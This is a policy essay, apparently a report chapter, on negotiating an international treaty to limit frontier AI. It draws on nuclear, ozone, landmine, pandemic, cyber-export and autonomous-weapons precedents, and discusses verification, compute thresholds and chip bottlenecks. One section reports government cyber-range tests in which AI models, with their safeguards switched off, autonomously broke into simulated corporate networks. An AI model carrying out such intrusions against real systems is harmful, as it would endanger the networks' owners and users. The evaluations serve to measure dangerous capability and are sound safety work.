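The UN's first resolution was about atomic weapons. *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems*, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 January 1946, set up a commission to propose how to eliminate these weapons "from national armaments" and how to protect complying states against those that cheated, by inspection and other means. The resolution passed by 47 votes to none, but it did not oblige any state to disarm.

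An American committee produced the first detailed plan that March. Its expert advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would fail. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

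President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch left mining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto. He presented his version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to reverse the order, so that states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls.

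Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this order of steps was one of the main reasons the plan failed. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, after which the United States could have withdrawn with the information it wanted, having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that secrecy about its uranium and research was all the Soviet Union had to bargain with. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Any transition had to begin with one side exposed, and the two sides trusted each other less every month.

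Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them Soviet military secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival.

Much of the argument was about the veto, but it probably mattered less than that suggests. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, with or without a Security Council vote.

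Neither government wanted the deal badly enough in any case. Joseph Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control with inspection bodies, but documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that he mostly wanted to avoid looking unreasonable. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no reason to bargain it away, but it ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

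The commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the result meaningless. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined and that better policymaking would not have prevented it. They admit that they know far more about the American side than the Soviet one, but Gromyko's view supports their conclusion. Forty years after the vote, he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

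States then settled for a more limited arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promoted peaceful nuclear technology and inspected facilities that governments agreed to open to it, but it had no power to stop a country from building weapons. A 1963 treaty banned most nuclear tests. States first accepted a general limit on who could own nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. By then the world's arsenals had grown from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to tens of thousands.

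The 1968 treaty succeeded because it rested on a different bargain, one that asked much less of the strongest states than Baruch had. The five states that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and received access to civilian nuclear technology. By then the United States and the Soviet Union were both heavily armed, and after France and China had tested bombs, neither wanted any more nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

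### Pandemics

Leaders of more than 20 countries called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, a year into the Covid-19 pandemic. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted one on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but adoption only settled the text and did not bind any country to it.

Negotiators had left the hardest question, how to share pathogens and the benefits that come from them, to an annex. Countries cannot sign the pandemic agreement until they finish the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no text, as Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports, and three more rounds are due between January and March. The new target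 is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences in exchange for vaccines, tests and drugs from the companies that use them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of their output, at least half of it free. But rich countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. WHO would then not know which companies owed it vaccines. The rich countries' position has some merit, since scientists already use open databases and signing contracts could slow them down in an emergency. But poorer countries would be giving up the one thing they have to trade without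 any guarantee of getting something in return.

Negotiators in the September round did not agree even on basic terms, such as what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

### Which conditions recur

| Case | First shared text | First binding limits | Time to signature | Time to entry into force | What moved states most |
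|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, March 1985 (binding, without limits) | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 9 months | Scientific findings, the prospect of substitutes, a US-European bargain |
| Outer space | UN declaration, December 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | 3 years 1 month | 3 years 10 months | A shared interest of the two superpowers, at little cost to either |
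| Landmines | Ottawa call, October 1996 | Mine Ban Convention, December 1997 | 1 year 2 months | 2 years 5 months | Campaigners and a few willing governments |
| Atomic energy | UN resolution, January 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 22 years 5 months | 24 years 1 month | A bargain between states with the bomb and states without it |
| Pandemics | Leaders' call, March 2021 | None in force; agreement adopted May 2025 | Not yet open | Not in force | A crisis, with no bargain yet on sharing benefits |

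These cases are not a random sample. Four of them are well known largely because they ended in treaties, and nobody keeps a list of the declarations that governments forgot. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, for example, governments agreed on principles for forests, and 34 years later there is still no global forest treaty. The intervals also depend on when one starts counting. The ozone treaty took ten years counting from the 1977 research plan, and the landmine treaty took five counting from the start of the groups' campaign.

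With that caution in mind, the size of the crisis seems to matter surprisingly little. Hiroshima and Covid-19 were by far the largest of the five shocks, but they preceded the two slowest cases. A shock brings governments into negotiations, but they still have to agree on what each will give up.

It seems to matter more that the states that have to comply give up little. Orbital bombs were nearly useless, DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and most of the countries that banned mines could defend themselves without them. This explanation is partly circular, because any concession looks small once a state has made it, but it also fits the states that refused. The largest military powers thought they still needed mines and stayed out of the ban, and Stalin wanted a bomb more than he feared an arms race.

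Having a draft and a deadline early on also helped the ozone and landmine negotiators. Pandemic negotiators have missed several deadlines, so a deadline does not help much when the parties disagree about who pays. Keeping the group small may also help. One scholar interviewed in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* remarked that 20 people agree more easily than 200. Ozone negotiators could bring in most developing countries later because those countries used few CFCs, but WHO cannot do the same because the next dangerous virus could appear anywhere.

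### A step towards a treaty, or a replacement for one

Scholars disagree about whether non-binding texts (often called soft law) lead to binding ones. Abbott and Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argue that they can, because a soft agreement is easier to reach and lets governments learn about a problem and about each other before they commit. The space declaration fits this view well, since the treaty's drafters could reuse language that every government had already accepted. The declarations that North Sea ministers issued on pollution from 1984, which Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad examined in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (2006), also fit it well. Ministers agreed to sharper cuts in these declarations than they had in binding agreements, and binding rules followed.

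*The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (Downs, Danish and Barsoom, 2000) found little evidence that environmental agreements designed to start out broad and weak and become stricter later produced deeper cooperation. One reason is that reluctant states are members from the start and can slow the others down. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adds that when powerful states disagree over who should gain, they may use a non-binding text to weaken a binding one. The forest principles seem to have taken the place of a binding treaty, since governments adopted another non-binding text when they returned to the subject in 2007.

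Climate treaties show that a binding treaty can contain non-binding commitments. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. More than 190 parties joined, but as the Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out, countries can promise little and leave the work to others.

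Both sides of the dispute have trouble showing what a declaration caused, because governments that are ready for limits may issue one on the way to a treaty they would have agreed to anyway. The five cases at least suggest that soft texts lead to limits when the main states want roughly the same thing but still have facts or wording to settle, as with ozone and space. When states disagreed over who would bear the costs, a vaguer text postponed the disagreement. The texts that led to limits quickly also tended to specify the next step, as when the Vienna resolution and Axworthy's call each set a date for a conference to adopt or sign a treaty.

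### Where AI stands now

Some of these conditions hold for AI. The break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents that followed shocked governments, and Norway and Finland are leading a group of willing states much as Canada did. But Canada's partners owned landmines and could give them up, so their treaty had effects even without the great powers. Most of the states that signed the September call have no frontier models to limit.

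The cost condition holds only for modest duties, such as admitting outside evaluators or reporting incidents. A cap on training would be a far greater burden for the companies and for the US and Chinese governments. No AI developer has a safer product ready to sell once the law removes the dangerous one, as DuPont did. The laboratory heads who endorsed a slowdown in September would give up revenue without gaining a new market.

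The incident channel between the United States and China falls far short of what the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1966, when both proposed drafts of the space treaty within weeks of each other. There is also no bargain between countries with advanced AI and those without it, although the Bridgetown proposals for shared pools of chips could become part of one.

The clearest gap is the lack of a draft treaty with a date for adopting it. The framework Guterres proposed has a deadline but is not meant to be a treaty. The space powers went from a declaration to a signed treaty in about three years. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration just over three years ago and have not begun to negotiate limits on frontier models.

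## How AI differs from nuclear, chemical and biological technology

International inspectors verify compliance with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The difference is partly political and partly technical, since a uranium enrichment plant is much harder to hide than a flask of bacteria. AI resembles both, because training a frontier model takes a building full of specialised chips, but the finished model fits on a portable drive.

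### Telling military from civilian use

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limit some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties matter more. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the two uses develop along separate paths, where states deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

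When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), a state can cheat without hiding anything, so other states need to monitor it closely. If the technology is also highly integrated, close monitoring is dangerous because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect negotiations to fail there.

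They tested this on 24 military technologies. They split the ones that had changed greatly over time into separate periods, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, both with agreements (such as long-range missiles after 1970) | 16 cases, all with agreements, although in 3 of them the victors imposed limits on defeated countries |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, 3 with agreements (nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons) | 5 cases, 1 with an agreement (biological weapons since 1953), which has no verification |

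Cold War rockets show how arms control can depend on telling military technology from civilian technology. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Spacecraft were harder to tell apart, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and three rounds of talks on those weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

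Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although their table records no attempt to limit them. They also score chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same: each has few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they put the technologies in different categories, and only the chemical treaty has inspectors. A property they did not score must explain the difference.

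They place AI firmly in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI will look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. Governments will not let rivals inspect that code because so much else depends on it.

This conclusion goes beyond their data. Their sample excludes both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons, so most AI would not have qualified. They also studied limits on military use, whereas a rule on frontier models need not depend on use. A duty to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP would apply equally to an army and a drug company, and an inspector would have to measure the run but not guess its purpose. That removes much of the first problem but leaves the second, since a single data centre may serve both the army and the drug company.

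Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, states might promise not to use AI against each other's hospitals, without limiting the models that could carry out such attacks. They concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. A promise about use also does little to protect against loss of control.

### What monitoring gives away

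Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of the danger that monitoring creates. One state could arm in secret, and another wants to prevent it. If one leaves out the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat on a deal as long as:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, G is what the state would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected net gain.

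A technology that lets a secret project succeed quickly needs far closer monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and p is 10%. Monitors then need at least a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat. If p doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, they need at least a seven-in-eight chance.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. If they learn too much, their government may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

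Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust German limits without inspections. The great powers' most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard.

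These cases and the Cold War together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But that figure measures the size of the arms races, not how often the trade-off prevented an agreement.

In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. This assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which is reasonable for a nuclear reactor but not for a trained AI model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte. A state that had deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that it had kept no copy.

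The trade-off is also likely to be severe for AI. Inspectors at a missile base might memorise its layout but could not carry off a missile, whereas inspectors at an AI laboratory could copy the training methods and weights, which are both the secret and the asset. Better instruments may not solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that small satellites and AI can help states check compliance, but the same information can give them a military advantage. Verification designers are therefore looking for ways to measure a training run without seeing its contents.

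An essay in War on the Rocks recommends applying arms control's methods to AI without expecting the same results. Some Cold War agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. Governments have less reason to accept parity if they think the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly.

### Five technologies compared

| | Physical bottleneck | Visibility | Spread of knowledge | Private ownership | Speed of change |
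|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Strong: enriched uranium or plutonium | Large plants, but civilian and military ones look alike | Basic physics is public; weapon designs are secret | Limited, under close state control | Slow |
| Chemical | Moderate: armies need tonnes of agent and its ingredients | Production can hide in ordinary chemical plants | Wide | High | Slow |
| Biological | Weak: a small sample can grow | Low: small laboratories, microscopic agents | Wide and growing | High, alongside universities and state laboratories | Fast |
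| Cyber | Almost none: ordinary computers are enough | Very low until an attack | Wide | High | Very fast |
| AI | Strong for training, weak for running a finished model | Large data centres are visible; their computations and copies of models are not | Basic methods are public; the best techniques are trade secrets | Very high | Very fast |

The physical bottleneck may be the property missing from Vaynman and Volpe's scores. A country that destroys its chemical weapons has to make tonnes of agent to rebuild its arsenal, which gives inspectors something to find, whereas it could regrow destroyed biological weapons from a vial it had kept.

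Private ownership matters because the governments that negotiated nuclear treaties mostly owned what they were giving up. Frontier models belong to companies, so a government that ratified an AI treaty would be promising to restrict property it does not own. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which established inspections even though chemical companies pressed negotiators to limit them to protect trade secrets. But the convention banned weapons that these companies mostly did not sell, while an AI treaty would restrict the main product of the companies it covered.

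Knowledge about AI has spread unevenly. Barnett observes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This obstacle to secrecy will not last if AI systems take over the research.

### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Cyber weapons are the technology in the table most similar to AI, and governments have already tried to control trade in them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should require an export licence. It is not a treaty, and members apply its list through their own laws. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how the group, which then had 41 members, added "intrusion software" to the list in 2013. The Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were using Western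 software to spy on dissidents, and Britain and France wanted to stop the sales.

The drafters defined intrusion software by its function, as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or changes how a program runs so that it follows outside instructions. They tried to be careful by requiring exporters to have a licence for the tools that operate such software and the technology for developing it, but not for the software itself.

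The definition of intrusion software caused trouble because defenders study attacks by building them. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. That program could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Security products also hook into other programs and change how they run, so companies such as Symantec and FireEye feared that the definition covered their products too.

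In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that went further than the Wassenaar text. Under the proposal's guidance, a researcher might have needed a licence to send an exploit abroad or share it with a foreign national. The department withdrew the proposal after many objections. By then every other member had put the control into national law, according to a participant's account in The Hill. In December 2016 an American team that included security experts asked for narrower wording, but the other members did not agree.

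The group rewrote the control a year later. It now covered software "specially designed for command and control" of intrusion software. It exempted people who share information to fix flaws or respond to attacks, as well as software for updates that a system's owner has authorised. The correction took four years, and Hinck doubted that it protected every legitimate tool.

An AI treaty could easily repeat this mistake. A ban on models that can break into networks would also cover the models that defenders use to find flaws before criminals do. It would also obstruct government testers, who have to let a model attack something to find out whether it can. The Wassenaar members could revise their list at a yearly meeting, but changing a definition in the body of a treaty may require a formal amendment. Negotiators would do better to involve security researchers when they write the definition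 than to consult them three years later.

### How a fixed compute threshold ages

A limit on training compute avoids the problem of defining harmful software, but it has a different weakness. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the compute needed for a capability starts at C₀ and halves every h months, then after t months it is:

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If the compute required for a given capability halves every 8 months, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will require 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, after three halvings.

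The most widely used estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is slightly slower. They examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still relies on this figure. Barnett cites a wider range, from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year. The last column below shows how many chips a 116-day run would need if each chip performs 10^15 operations per second. Today it would need about 10,000.

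| Estimate | Halving time | Compute needed after two years | Chips for a 116-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14.3 months | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,100 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,400 |
| Barnett, 3-fold a year | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,100 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 4.5 months | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 250 |
| Barnett, 60-fold a year | 2.0 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 |

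An AI treaty might set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and then take four years and three months to enter into force, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. By then, according to the central estimate, a developer could reach the same capability with a seventieth of that compute.

These figures hold only if past progress continues and everyone benefits equally, and neither is certain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training: a new network design, the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. If that is right, small developers gain less from progress than the average, and a cap on compute might slow the progress that would otherwise make the cap less effective. However, Ho and colleagues measured only the initial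 stage of training. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem, and a threshold on training compute does not count that computation.

Negotiators would also have to decide what the threshold is for. If it is meant to catch the most advanced models, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to about 1.7 × 10^27 after two years, because the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If it is meant to catch models that pose a particular danger, such as help with building a pathogen, it would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10^25 over the same period. The two figures differ more than 100-fold. A procedure for updating the threshold would not settle which purpose it should serve, and each reduction would bring smaller developers under the treaty.

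### The speed of progress in hacking

Test results show how quickly AI can gain a dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps. AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in April 2026, and no publicly released model had done so before.

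The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

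Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. The models' goal was to take control of the research section of a fictional company's network, and they received no hints. They formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168.

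The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start. The results do not prove that either model could break into a well-defended company. They are better evidence of how fast AI is progressing, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. The institute had kept raising its forecasts during 2026, and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

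Capabilities also spread quickly. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. July's comparison came before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview, so the gap may widen again. But British officials think open-weight models could have abilities similar to the Astra models' in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took nine months, which was quick for a treaty. At the pace AISI measured, a hacking skill that only one company's model had at the start of such talks could be available in a free, downloadable model by the end.

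### Whether chips are a good enough bottleneck

The best argument for controlling AI by treaty is that only a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, whereas thousands of laboratories own the equipment for growing microbes. These factories rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wants governments to use this bottleneck to ban training above a set threshold and to move large groups of chips into monitored data centres.

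The argument holds up well for training. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and a project of that size is difficult to hide because it needs so much electricity and money. Inspectors have nothing comparable to look for in biology.

The comparison between AI chips and fissile material is much weaker once a model exists, because the same model can run on just a few chips. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, so controlling the material limits the number of bombs. One training run can supply any number of copies of a model, so in this respect a finished model is more like a pathogen than a bomb.

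Chips may also become less of a bottleneck for training itself. Smugglers can move them out of sight, governments can stockpile them before a ban, and developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites. Greater efficiency makes all of this easier, since 1,400 chips are easier to hide than 10,000. A bomb physically requires a minimum amount of fissile material, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for training a dangerous model. Barnett concludes that governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold back development for more than a few months. Checking what researchers are working on would be much harder than counting chips. Barnett's list of weaknesses in compute-based controls is more persuasive than an opponent's would be because he supports those controls.

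Chips are therefore a better bottleneck than any in biology, but a temporary one. Barnett thinks governments could recover from losing track of chips, though with difficulty, but would find it almost impossible to undo advances in efficiency or the release of a dangerous model. A treaty on training would have to take effect before anyone trained the models it was meant to prevent. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor every small cluster of chips that could run a copy.

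## Choosing a forum and agreeing to negotiate

If a treaty has to be in force before anyone trains the models it forbids, governments need to start negotiating soon. They first need a mandate, a joint decision on what to negotiate and how. A complete mandate settles the forum, the subject, the deadline, the rule for making decisions, and whether the result will be legally binding.

Governments have not adopted a mandate to negotiate binding limits on frontier models. Such a mandate would have to specify who takes part, where they meet, what the treaty covers, whether it is legally binding, when talks must end and how decisions are made, as in this invented example: "A conference open to all states shall meet in Geneva and conclude, by 30 June 2028, a legally binding treaty on independent testing of frontier models and reporting of serious incidents, deciding by a two-thirds majority where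 consensus fails."

States would argue over nearly every phrase. If the words "legally binding" were left out, a government could take part for two years and then insist on guidelines. One state could block a text that all the others supported if there were no voting rule. Limiting the subject to testing and incidents would make it easier for Washington and Beijing to take part, but would exclude a cap on training from the negotiations.

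Governments have argued over these points for more than a decade in talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets using sensor data instead of human input. The table compares the mandate the talks had from 2023, the one campaigners requested in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), and the one governments adopted in November 2026. Diplomats use "instrument" to mean any formal document, binding or not.

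| | 2023 mandate | Campaigners' request | November 2026 mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Expert group under an existing weapons convention | Negotiations under the same convention | Expert group under the same convention |
| Subject | "Elements" of an instrument | A protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others | An instrument, with its content still open |
| Deadline | Report by November 2026 | One year | 2028 |
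| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus, with a majority route if that fails | Consensus |
| Legal status | Open | Binding | Open; the experts will recommend one |

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The debate over autonomous weapons reached the UN in 2013, when an independent expert warned the Human Rights Council that these weapons might attack civilians in breach of the laws of war. A year later it moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. The landmine talks under this convention failed in 1996. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

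The first mandate for talks on lethal autonomous weapons only allowed experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal expert group. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, India, Cuba and others objected to most of the group's draft report in 2021. The Belgian chair therefore had to issue it as a personal summary, which left that year's review conference with little to build on.

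In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group got three years, longer than usual, but met for only ten days a year. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this tied the convention to low ambitions until 2026, the year by which Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a finished treaty. Procedural disputes were by then taking up much of the parties' time. Their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

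The group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with a text that could serve as a first draft. By then 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, wanted to move on to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine others, including China, abstained.

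Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the convention's review conference, which meets every five years, launch those negotiations in November. The United States had proposed a five-year process that would end in non-binding guidelines.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled within hours. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers, including the European Union, speak only at the end, and that no other state backed the demand. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* had explained the week before that Russia wanted to keep the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, got around the veto by holding the talks informally. The talks continued, but the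 parties never reviewed how well states were carrying out the existing convention, which was one of the reasons for meeting.

Diplomats argued for hours over a few words before reaching a deal. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to the treaty advocate Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will report in 2028.

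A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly created a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted the committee's treaty. But the cybercrime mandate specified a convention. The weapons mandate leaves the form of the result open, and the experts will recommend whether their text should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Opponents will therefore have at least two more chances to stop a treaty, when the group adopts its recommendation and when the parties decide what to do with it.

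### Who supported binding rules

Reports agree on most of the opponents. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. Of the two most prominent opponents, diplomats accused Russia of obstructing the talks in bad faith but said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian.

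On the other side, a campaigners' count halfway through the conference found 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

Sources disagree on where France and Germany stood. Antena 3 lists both as opponents of binding law, while IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Most likely, they stood somewhere in between. Stanciuc reports that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. A year earlier, both had signed a joint paper from states that were ready to negotiate.

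China's position is deliberately unclear. It favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", according to Excélsior, and in Geneva it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China risks little by holding this position as long as Russia and the United States block an agreement, so the position is weak evidence of what China would sign.

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

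Fihn's description fits the record better. In 12 years, the mandate's verb has changed from "discuss" to "formulate" to "elaborate", while armies have begun using increasingly autonomous weapons. But the group's agreed text would save time if the United States and Russia changed their minds, or if the other states decided to go ahead without them.

### Four routes to a treaty

States that want binding rules on AI can choose among at least four routes.

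| Route | Example | Speed | Coverage | Risk that the United States or China stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus body | Autonomous weapons talks, since 2014 | Slow; 12 years without a mandate to negotiate a treaty | Potentially all major powers | Low once there is a treaty, but either can prevent one |
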